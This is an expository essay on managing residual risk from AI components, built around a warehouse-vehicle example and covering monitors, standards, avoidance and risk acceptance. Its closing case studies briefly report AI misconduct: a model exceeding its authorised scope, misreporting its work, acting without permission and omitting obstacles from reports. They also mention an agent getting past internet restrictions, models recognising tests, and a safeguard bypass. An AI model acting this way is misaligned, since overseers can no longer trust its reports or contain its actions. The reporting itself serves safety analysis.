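Two devices can fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose one encounter in 100 takes place in a dim, dusty aisle, where the detector and the scanner each fail one time in ten. Everywhere else, both always work. Each device then has an overall failure rate of 0.001, which is what a test would measure. But both fail in one in 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the scanner fails in a tenth of the encounters that the detector misses. The fleet injures one person a year, a hundred times the number expected from multiplying the two overall rates.

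*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in driving data. The researchers ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only (laser ranging) detector on the same recorded scenes and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 15.6% of all objects but 27.8% of those that the camera detector missed. In that range, 5.2% of objects were missed by both detectors, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. For pedestrians at all distances, the lidar detector missed 50.8% overall and 64.1% of those that the camera detector missed.

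These miss rates are high partly because they include distant and mostly hidden objects, and because a detection in the wrong place counts as a miss. The lidar detector is also a learned component, unlike the warehouse scanner. The figures are good evidence that the misses overlap, but we can't infer from them how strongly rare failures would overlap. If a device misses 15.6% of objects overall, its miss rate on objects the other device missed can be at most 6.4 times as high. For a device that fails once in 1,000 times, the factor could be as high as 1,000.

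Some accident models include such dependence from the start. In some experiments, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that the software that chooses the car's manoeuvre fails 100 to 1,000 times as often after a perception failure as after a correct detection. The results therefore show the effect of a given amount of dependence, but not how much a real car has.

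Shared parts are another cause. The detector and the scanner may use the same brakes. If the brakes fail once in 10,000 stops, the fleet injures one person a year even if both devices detect everyone. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes less obvious shared faults in vehicles that fuse data from several sensors. Software can freeze or delay the images before fusion. A calibration fault can shift the system's estimates of where objects are while every sensor still appears to work normally.

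When layers share parts, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Jahanian's own method lists the subsystems that each safety function needs and considers every combination of working and broken subsystems. A road tunnel with ten subsystems has 1,024 such combinations. The method handles shared brakes well, but it assumes that subsystems fail independently, so it does not account for two sensors that both perform poorly in the same dim aisle.

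The usual remedy is diversity. For redundant learned components, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, and using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. This is hard to show, because a simulation can include only the causes its designers thought of. A camera and a laser scanner differ more than two networks trained on similar pictures, so there is reason to expect a lower b, but the operator still has to estimate its value.

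### A conventional safety channel

The backup described in TR 5469 is a function built without AI, such as a second controller or a switch that cuts the power. The warehouse scanner is such a function. It measures distances and stops the vehicle when anything enters a zone ahead. It does not need to recognise a person, so a costume or a missing high-visibility vest does not affect it.

The zone has to be longer than the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

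stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs 3 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second it needs 1 metre. A heavier load or a wet floor lengthens both distances. Even a perfect scanner cannot protect someone who steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead of the faster vehicle. A scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor may also miss a person leaning into the lane from a ladder.

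Conventional code can also enforce limits around the learned component, as the walking-pace rule does. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body for engineers, compares this layer of code to a safety jacket, while TR 5469 uses the term "safety cage". The limits must allow for momentum. A rule that applies the brakes one metre from an obstacle is useless at 2 metres per second. A better rule caps the speed according to the distance from the obstacle, so that the vehicle can always stop in time.

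If tight limits are too simple, the system behaves much like the limiter and the AI adds little, as TR 5469 warns. For example, if a scanner stops a vehicle for every pallet, a person detector adds nothing to the decision to stop. The detector can still be useful if it recognises people from farther away and slows the vehicle early, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it.

How often the scanner must act then depends on how often the detector misses. The IET points out that an AI system may place more demands on a safety system, and so increase the risk that the safety system responds incorrectly. If retraining doubled the detector's misses, the scanner, though unchanged, would have to act twice as often, and injuries would also double.

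### Limits on where and when the vehicles run

An operator can also keep the vehicles out of situations where the detector may do badly. The operational design domain for the warehouse might exclude dim aisles, the staff canteen and any hour when visitors are on the floor. These limits work only if something enforces them. A light meter can stop a vehicle that enters a dark aisle, but no equally simple sensor can detect a visitor who doesn't know the site.

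Limiting the number of encounters reduces expected injuries by the same proportion, whatever the value of p, only if the remaining encounters are as easy for the detector as those the operator removed. The detector in the earlier example misses one person in a million on average but one crouching person in 10,000, and someone is crouching in 50 of the 10,000 yearly encounters. Fences close off 99 of every 100 crossings, but the technicians who crouch beside the lane to repair the shelves still need access. If all 50 of those encounters are among the 100 that remain, expected injuries fall by only about half, from 0.01 to about 0.005 a year.

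Running the vehicles only at night has the same drawback. If the number of encounters fell from 10,000 to 500 but poor light made the detector 20 times as likely to miss each person, the expected number of misses would stay the same. The maximum number of collisions would still fall, because 500 encounters can cause at most 500 collisions. To estimate the risk more precisely, the operator needs to know who is still on the floor at night and how reliably the detector detects them.

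### Lower speed and softer collisions

Reducing speed makes a collision less severe even when every sensor has failed. A 500-kilogram vehicle has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 250 at 1 metre per second. The slower vehicle also gives people more time to move out of the way, and its camera takes twice as many pictures per metre travelled.

Jahanian, much like the OPSS lexicon, uses "mitigation" only for functions that reduce the consequences of an accident without helping to prevent it. This distinction affects how the operator checks the result, because the agreed limit is on the number of injuries. A change that turned every broken leg into a bruise would not help to meet it. Jahanian's method can group consequences by severity and compare the frequency of each group with its own tolerable limit, which would give the operator credit for making injuries less severe.

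Even a slow, low-energy vehicle could keep pushing someone against a shelf, so the operator would also need to limit the motor's force. Slower vehicles also move fewer goods. If the operator bought twice as many vehicles to keep up with orders, people might meet them twice as often.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input and likely misses

A runtime monitor monitors the learned component during operation and triggers a safe action when it detects signs of a possible failure. It may check whether the camera image resembles the training data, whether the output is plausible, or whether the network's internal signals look normal. If the monitor is also learned, the operator has to show that it does not make the same mistakes as the component it monitors.

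*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-based aircraft landing, uses three measures of a monitor's performance. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, and residual hazard is the share that it accepts. Availability cost is the share of safe images that it rejects. Residual hazard corresponds to b in the backup formula, although it is measured per image rather than per encounter.

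Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that flags images in which an object detector may have missed people (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*). It compares the internal signals of the detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects the image if the two diverge. They tested it on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people, with the alarm threshold tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people across all the photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs the monitor accepted.

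Three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar input hardly helped, reaching only 65.1% to 65.5% on the same test, probably because a detector often misses people in familiar scenes, for example when they are small or partly hidden. An operator who uses such a method therefore shouldn't assume that it will catch most misses. The new monitor was also weaker when the image style changed. Across drawings, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual images, YOLOv8 found an average of 34.2% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 29.8% to 32.8% for the three standard methods.

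In the main test, YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images. This rate is not an estimate for the warehouse, because everyday photographs with crowds in the background are a harder test than one person in front of a vehicle. The relative improvement is more informative. The monitor cut the miss rate in accepted images by a factor of 2.3, whereas the laser scanner example needs a factor of 1,000.

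Another method corrects the perception output instead of rejecting it. It uses earlier data to infer which true situations could have produced each output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a test on 54 simulated driving scenarios. The car finished all of them safely with perfect perception, but only nine with a learned perception system. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe and failed in the remaining 12 (27%). In those 12, the true situation lay outside the inferred range, so the assumption behind the method's safety guarantee did not hold.

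An alarm can also come too late. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. The experimenters restored saved points in each run to find how late an intervention could still have prevented the failure. When the robot carried on after an alarm, every monitor's alarm came too late in more than half of the episodes where this comparison was possible. One monitor had a target false alarm rate of 5% but a rate of 26.5% in use. All the failures were tasks that ran out of time, so the delays do not transfer directly to collisions. They still give the warehouse operator a reason to test whether an alarm leaves enough room to brake, because the share of failures detected does not measure this.

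### Human supervision

Safety engineers have traditionally relied on a responsible human operator as the fallback. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) argues that they can no longer assume this fallback for AI systems that act increasingly autonomously in open environments.

Part of the problem is the fading attention that Kroll and Berzins describe. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. An attendant who watches the warehouse vehicles on a screen has a similar job, but the events are even rarer. A better detector gives the attendant less practice at stepping in. The fleet meets about 27 people a day, so if the detector misses one in 1,000, the attendant has to step in about once every five weeks. If it misses one in a million, the attendant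 may go a whole career without a real emergency.

The attendant also has little time to react. If they take 1.5 seconds to notice a missed person and press the button, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres before the brakes engage and needs another 2 metres to stop.

The operator can measure b for the attendant by switching the detector off at random moments while a dummy stands in the lane. If the attendant stops the vehicle in 90 of 100 trials, b is about 0.1, and a fleet whose detector misses one person in 1,000 would injure about one person a year. The true b is probably higher, since people who expect a drill pay more attention. Supervision works better for decisions that leave time to think. The IET's example is an AI assistant that is not allowed to approve safety-related work without human oversight, where the person can take several minutes to check.

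### What the standards give credit for

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by how much the safety function depends on it. The warehouse examples here are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The detector alone decides when to brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network reports a dirty lens |
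| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with or without automated decisions | A tool generates test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The detector slows the vehicle early, so the scanner acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated so that it has no effect | A parcel counter runs on its own computer |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, and class III covers AI for which no known methods reduce the risk enough. The software libraries that a neural network runs on may belong in class I, but the trained model is more likely to belong in class II or III.

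At level D, the existing methods for reducing risk apply to every class. At the other levels, there is no accepted method for class III. Adding a scanner that meets the limit on its own moves the detector from A1 to C, where its failure is no longer critical to keeping the risk acceptable. To reach D, the operator would have to show that the detector cannot affect the scanner's work at all, including how often the scanner has to act.

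Under TR 5469, the AI may keep learning in operation only at level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) counts this as an advantage of level D, because updating can help a model in a complex environment. A warehouse detector at any other level would have to stay fixed between releases.

The classification is guidance and gives no figure for how much a given backup should reduce the estimated risk. Some engineers also dispute its foundations. Peter Bernard Ladkin, for instance, uses the example of adaptive control to criticise how TR 5469 describes the architecture and behaviour of AI subsystems.

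ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, according to the summary in *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application, and a comment period on it ended on 11 April 2026. The IET had expected the specification to appear during 2026.

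In 2024, ISO published a separate document for car makers, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*). Its scope includes architectural measures for controlling failures. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

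ISO/PAS 8800 does not tell a manufacturer how much a backup counts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand back to the driver in others. Under ISO 26262, the credit a backup earns depends on whether it is independent and catches a large enough share of failures. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor as such a mechanism. Developers can measure that share for failures they have already collected, but the operator most needs the monitor for the detector's unknown failures.

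### Needless stops and the next estimate

Any device that can stop the vehicle can also stop it when there is no danger. Rueß and Burton note that an emergency braking system can cause severe harm by braking when it shouldn't. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of safe images would reject one every two seconds on average. The vehicle would hardly move unless the braking software waited for several rejections in a row, and that delay would leave less distance in which to stop.

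A system can easily achieve a low miss rate if it is allowed to raise many false alarms. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment with one participant, in which a robot's warning system had a miss rate of 0.0% but 65.0% false-positive frames. The system used only a person's sideways position and ignored their distance, so it treated people far away as if they were in danger. For a system that locates people accurately, the paper recommends estimating the distance and adding an explicit safety margin, which engineers can reduce as the estimates improve.

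Needless stops can make the unknown miss rate matter again. Suppose the scanner causes 20,000 needless stops a year, about five or six per vehicle each day, and one in 100,000 injures someone. That adds 0.2 injuries a year, twenty times the limit. The scanner prevents about ten injuries a year if the detector misses one person in 1,000, but only 0.01 if it misses one in a million. It therefore prevents more injuries than it causes only if the detector misses more than one person in 50,000. The operator can avoid having to guess whether the miss rate is above or below that figure by making stops less dangerous, for example by braking more gently, strapping down the loads and keeping forklifts farther back.

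The operator therefore has to re-estimate the residual risk after adding any measure and whenever the assumptions behind the estimate change. For example, a new shelf layout changes who meets the vehicles, and a heavier load changes their stopping distance. The IET calls for a safety impact analysis after a modification, in line with IEC 61508. It also suggests regular monitoring for changes in the AI or its surroundings during use, along with a version of the short safety briefing that work crews hold before a job. TR 5469 adds that incident records from operation can provide continuing evidence of safety, although a fleet that meets its limit would produce very few such records.

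The more credit the operator gave the detector, the more work a new estimate takes. If the operator relied on a miss rate of one in 1,000, it needs new evidence for that figure after each retraining. If it gave the detector no credit, the calculation already assumes that the detector misses everyone, so retraining cannot make the estimate of missed-person collisions too low as long as the scanner remains separate. The operator must still check whether the new version brakes more often when nobody is there.

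## Avoidance by removing the hazard or withholding the system

Even if the operator doesn't count on the detector to reduce risk, heavy vehicles still move among people, and the scanner and brakes have to stop the vehicles every time. The operator could instead keep people and vehicles apart, so that there is nobody to detect.

### Designing the hazard out

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for this approach in a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He drew on the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people. Chemical plants often held large stocks of flammable liquid and relied on protective equipment to control the danger. Kletz argued that keeping less of the liquid would reduce the danger itself. Engineers now call this inherent safety, meaning that a process does little harm even when something goes wrong, and they usually list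 four methods for achieving it.

| Method | In a chemical plant | In the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise | Make the product in smaller batches | Run fewer vehicles at once |
| Substitute | Clean with detergent instead of a flammable solvent | Move the goods by conveyor |
| Moderate | Use a chemical in dilute form | Use lighter, slower vehicles |
| Simplify | Solve a problem in the design instead of adding equipment | Lay out lanes that no footpath crosses |

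Minimising and moderating count as mitigation here because some vehicles would still move among people. A conveyor removes the collision hazard but can trap a hand, so the operator has to assess the conveyor too.

Complete separation is also possible. Suppose a fence encloses the whole vehicle area, and pickers take goods from the vehicles through hatches. Technicians enter through a gate that cuts the vehicles' power when it opens. If they enter 50 times a year and the gate fails to cut the power once in 10,000 openings, a technician meets a live vehicle 0.005 times a year. Even if every meeting caused an injury, the total would be half the agreed limit of 0.01, and this calculation doesn't depend on p. The gate switch is ordinary hardware, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from data on its parts. They would still have to account for the risk that a colleague restarts the vehicles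 while someone is inside, which is why technicians on many sites fit their own padlock to the power switch.

Such changes are cheapest at the design stage, when moving a lane only means changing a drawing. Once the shelves are bolted down, moving it could close the site for weeks. An operator who waits for the detector's test results before considering a fence may therefore lose the chance to build one cheaply.

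### Partial and temporary avoidance

An operator can also avoid only part of a system, or avoid it for a time. Each form leaves something to estimate.

| Form of avoidance | Warehouse example | What the operator still has to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design the hazard out | Fence in the whole vehicle area | Failures of the gate |
| Use a conventional component | Fit a laser scanner and no detector | Failures of the scanner |
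| Exclude a use | Keep vehicles out of aisles under repair | Breaches of the rule, and the risk in other aisles |
| Delay | Keep the present trucks while tests continue | Injuries from the trucks in the meantime |
| Withdraw | Take the fleet out of service after an accident | The risk from whatever replaces it |
| Do not deploy | Never buy the fleet | The risk from the trucks, indefinitely |

Replacing the detector with a scanner avoids the uncertainty about the learned component, but it only mitigates the vehicle hazard, because the vehicles remain dangerous.

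Excluding a use works only as well as the exclusion is enforced. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 but reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers. It enforces this partly by training the model to refuse such requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds other safeguards, so the remaining 8.5% is not the failure rate of the whole system. Still, an exclusion enforced by a learned component has an uncertain failure rate of its own, unlike one enforced by a locked gate in front of an aisle.

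In August, OpenAI had already paused some of its work on the same model, Astra, but said it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

### When avoidance is the better response

The case for avoidance is much stronger when a system's failures could cause severe harm and the evidence about how often it fails is weak, because the operator can't rule out a high rate of irreversible accidents. Avoidance usually means giving up something useful, so neither condition is sufficient alone. If nobody knows how often a learned parcel counter makes mistakes, the operator can run it for a month and check the totals by hand. A failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people, but the evidence about airliners is strong enough for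 regulators to let them fly.

The case for avoidance is even stronger when mitigation doesn't work. No sensor can save someone who steps out just ahead of a fast vehicle. If the business depends on that speed, the operator has to separate people from vehicles or give up the fleet.

The cost of the alternative can be enough to decide whether to avoid the risk. If a conveyor does the same work as the fleet for nearly the same price and its hazards are well understood, the operator can buy it without estimating how likely the AI component is to fail. If the fleet is the only practical way to keep a medical warehouse running, it is much harder to give up, and the operator has more reason to spend money on testing and backups.

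Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, apply similar reasoning to general-purpose AI models. They consider harms such as help in making biological weapons, and doubt that anyone can adequately anticipate or mitigate every way these might arise. They recommend thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable unless developers mitigate it adequately, with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. The margin moves the decision in the right direction, but someone still has to choose its size. In the warehouse, a tenfold margin would make little difference when the estimate is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

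### Precaution, prudent avoidance and the objection to both

The precautionary principle addresses cases where the evidence is incomplete. Its best-known form is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't require anyone to ban an activity whose risk is unknown.

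A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where participants held that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. For the warehouse, this could amount to a ban, because the operator would have to wait 300 years if the only accepted proof were a clean test record.

Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a less demanding rule, prudent avoidance, in 1989. Nobody knew how much the electromagnetic fields around power lines harmed people, if at all. In a report for the US Congress, he and two colleagues recommended looking systematically for ways to keep people out of the fields, and adopting only those that seemed prudent given their cost and the state of the science. Colorado's utility regulator later told electricity companies to take steps of reasonable or modest cost, such as routing new lines away from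 schools and hospitals.

Supporters prefer prudent avoidance to ALARP because it doesn't need a numerical standard that the science cannot support. The warehouse operator could follow it by moving a lane while the site is still being designed, and would not have to cancel the fleet. The weakness is that whether a cost is modest depends on the benefit. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, taking only modest measures is far too lenient, and if it misses one in ten million, even cheap measures may be a waste. Prudent avoidance is therefore useful for choosing the first few measures but gives little help in deciding when to stop.

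Critics of precaution object that doing without a system has risks too. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each might cause serious harm. A regulator that blocks a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. The warehouse operator who rejects the driverless fleet keeps trucks with human drivers, who get tired and distracted.

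The objection is sound against anyone who counts only the new system's risks. It has less force against the Rio version, under which measures must be cost-effective, so it can count against a measure that it reduces safety elsewhere. The objection is also more serious if the alternative is a truck than if it is a well-guarded conveyor, in which case it is minor.

### Choosing between old trucks and a new fleet

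Suppose the warehouse now uses human-driven trucks that injure 0.02 people a year, or one every 50 years. (This is a better record than that of the forklifts in the earlier comparison, which injured someone every five years.) The new fleet will injure either 0.001 people a year, if its detector misses one person in ten million, or one person a year, if it misses one in 10,000. Let q be the probability of the bad case. Then:

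expected injuries per year with the fleet = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.001

This equals 0.02 when q = 0.019 / 0.999, or about 1.9%. Above that, the trucks are expected to cause fewer injuries. The threshold is low because the fleet can prevent at most 0.019 injuries a year but could add 0.98, about fifty times as many. The operator needs only a defensible view on whether q is above or below 1.9%. If an expert is 95% sure of the good case, q is 5%, and the trucks are still the better choice.

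Under the worst-case rule, the operator ignores q and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The trucks' worst outcome is 0.02 injuries a year and the fleet's is one, so the operator would choose the trucks however unlikely the bad case is. If q were one in a million, that would mean accepting about twenty times as many expected injuries to avoid the bad case. The result also depends heavily on which cases the operator lists. If a careless contractor could take over the trucks and injure two people a year, the operator would choose the fleet instead. The rule is easiest to defend when nobody can support any figure for q and the worst outcome is irreparable.

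A fixed limit can lead to a third answer. The agreed limit was 0.01 injuries a year, which the trucks already exceed. If q is 1.5%, the fleet would be expected to cause about 0.016 injuries a year, so it also exceeds the limit, although it is safer than the trucks. An operator who applied the limit only to new equipment would reject the fleet and keep the more dangerous trucks, which illustrates the critics' objection. If the limit applies to both, the operator has to find another option, such as the fenced area.

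Now suppose the operator can wait before choosing. It mounts the camera and detector on the existing trucks, keeps the drivers in control, and records whether the detector misses anyone. The trucks meet 10,000 people a year, and q starts at 10%. The operator switches to the fleet only if the detector misses nobody and q has fallen below 1.9%.

| Length of trial | q after a trial with no misses | Choice after such a trial | Expected injuries per year afterwards, averaged over all trial results |
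| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trial | 10% | Trucks | 0.02 |
| 1 year | 3.9% | Trucks | 0.02 |
| 2 years | 1.5% | Fleet | 0.016 |
| 5 years | 0.08% | Fleet | 0.0036 |

A one-year trial is useless for this decision, because the operator keeps the trucks whatever the result. After a five-year trial, the operator will probably switch, and expected injuries fall by about four-fifths. But the trucks stay in use during the trial, so if the detector is good, a five-year delay adds about 0.095 expected injuries, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of an injury that the fleet would have prevented.

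These trials are far shorter than 300 years because the operator assumes that only two miss rates are possible. A detector that misses one person in 100,000 would usually pass a five-year trial and then injure someone every ten years, more often than the trucks do. The results also apply only if people behave around a driverless vehicle as they do around a truck.

The operator could also learn by running the fleet and withdrawing it after the first injury. In the bad case, this would lead to about one injury. With q at 10%, the injuries the fleet would be expected to prevent in the good case would make up for that after about six years. On expected injuries alone, this is a reasonable plan for a site that will run for decades. But the operator would be using the people on the floor to find out whether the detector works. The plan also relies on the first accident being small, so it is no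 use for a system whose first failure could kill hundreds.

### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, withdrew its vehicles after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. This is the trapped pedestrian case in Koopman and Widen's collection.

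Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the United States and recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024, it returned to the roads in a few cities with people at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

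The regulator didn't need a failure rate to suspend Cruise. One accident had exposed a specific defect, and doubts about the company's candour weakened the rest of its evidence. Suspension also caused the public fairly little inconvenience, because San Francisco had other taxis. Cruise could correct the manoeuvre with a software update, but that would not restore trust in what it told regulators.

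### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, before any accident, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in the model's capabilities. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company believed that AI models could now find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. This was evidence about how much harm the model could help someone do, but how often anyone would misuse it remained unknown.

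Anthropic gave nearly 50 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could find weaknesses in their own software first. In June, it invited about 150 more organisations, including water, power and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Withholding the model from everyone would have denied these defenders its help, so Anthropic accepted the risk of a limited release while avoiding a general one.

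The restriction also gave Anthropic time to test safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its plan to try new ones on a less dangerous model before any wide release of models like Mythos. He thought the security risks were credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

On 9 June, sooner than the April decision might have suggested, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic justified the release by saying the new safeguards were robust enough. It had tuned them to err on the side of blocking and admitted that they would stop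 some harmless requests.

Researchers soon challenged that judgement by finding a way around the safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*, Anthropic then suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls at the end of June. The successful attempt shows that about two months of restriction had not removed the uncertainty about the safeguards, though a single success doesn't show how often they fail.

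Access has since widened. The latest versions, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), came out on 9 November and share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to be vetted for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos through a code-scanning product without that vetting. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop alone cannot support that claim, because it could reflect either fewer false alarms or more missed threats.

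### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, reported that the model performed worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

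The comparison with GPT-6 Astra resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the old one. OpenAI didn't need to know how often the new model would cause harm in use, because it already had GPT-6 Astra, which did better on these tests. Having GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, also meant that OpenAI lost little by withholding the new model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

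The decision applied only to the release, and OpenAI kept the underlying model. It hoped to train the same base model further for later versions, so the risk of training and testing it inside the company remained. That risk was real, since OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI said those models did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since resumed that training with internet access cut off.

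On 17 November, seven weeks after scrapping version 6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the faults that kept version 6.1 from release. OpenAI may have judged the fault milder this time, or decided that the model's strengths outweighed it, but its statements about version 6.1 are too general for an outsider to tell which. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

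## Acceptance, and who decides on what evidence

Outsiders can only guess at OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety engineers try to avoid this kind of doubt by recording each decision to accept a risk, so that others can check what the decision-maker knew.

### What the record contains

Suppose the warehouse operator has fenced off 99 of every 100 crossings, which leaves about 100 encounters a year. The operator's risk estimate assumes the detector provides no protection and relies on the laser scanner, which stopped the vehicle in all 30,000 staged trials with a dummy. An acceptance record might look like this (the entries are invented).

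| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A vehicle hits someone at one of the remaining crossings |
| Residual risk | At most 0.01 injuries a year: 100 encounters, with a scanner failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Uncertainty | The failure rate is a 95% upper bound, from trials with a standing dummy. Nobody has tested a person leaning in from a ladder |
| Measure rejected | Enclosing the whole vehicle area for £400,000, about forty times the value of the deaths it would prevent in ten years |
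| People exposed | Four technicians and the visiting lorry drivers |
| Conditions | No more than 100 crossings a year; the scanner stays separate from the detector; the acceptance expires after 12 months |
| Accepted by | The operations director |

Without the entry on uncertainty, a reader could mistake 0.01 for a measured injury rate. The director might accept a figure based on 30,000 trials but refuse the same figure if it were a guess. The entry also shows that the next test worth paying for is one with the person on the ladder.

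The rejected measure belongs in the record with its estimated cost and benefit, because either can change. If a supplier later offers the enclosure for £40,000, or the number of crossings triples, the next manager can redo the calculation from those figures, but not from a note that the enclosure was "too expensive".

The person who signs off on the risk needs the power to avoid or mitigate it instead. A shift manager who can neither buy a fence nor stop the fleet can only acknowledge the risk. The detector's developers should supply evidence but shouldn't make the decision, because they have an interest in the outcome.

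### Who may sign in American defence

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. DoD's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), an instruction that replaced the systems-engineering part of an older acquisition policy, now specifies who holds that authority. Higher risks must be accepted by more senior officials.

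| Risk level | Who may accept it |
| --- | --- |
| Low or Medium | The program manager |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| High | The component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a service such as the Army |

The authority must sign before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree to any Serious or High risk.

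Tests need their own risk acceptance, because a test can create hazards that don't exist in service, or have protections, such as an empty range, that won't exist later. The team therefore reviews each test, or each series of tests with the same equipment and surroundings, and someone accepts the risks only for that test or series.

Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, so they have the strongest motive to accept a risk. Having a more senior official decide on the larger risks reduces the influence of that motive. It also makes acceptance slow and embarrassing, which gives the manager a reason to fix the hazard instead. But the senior official usually knows the system only from a summary written by program staff.

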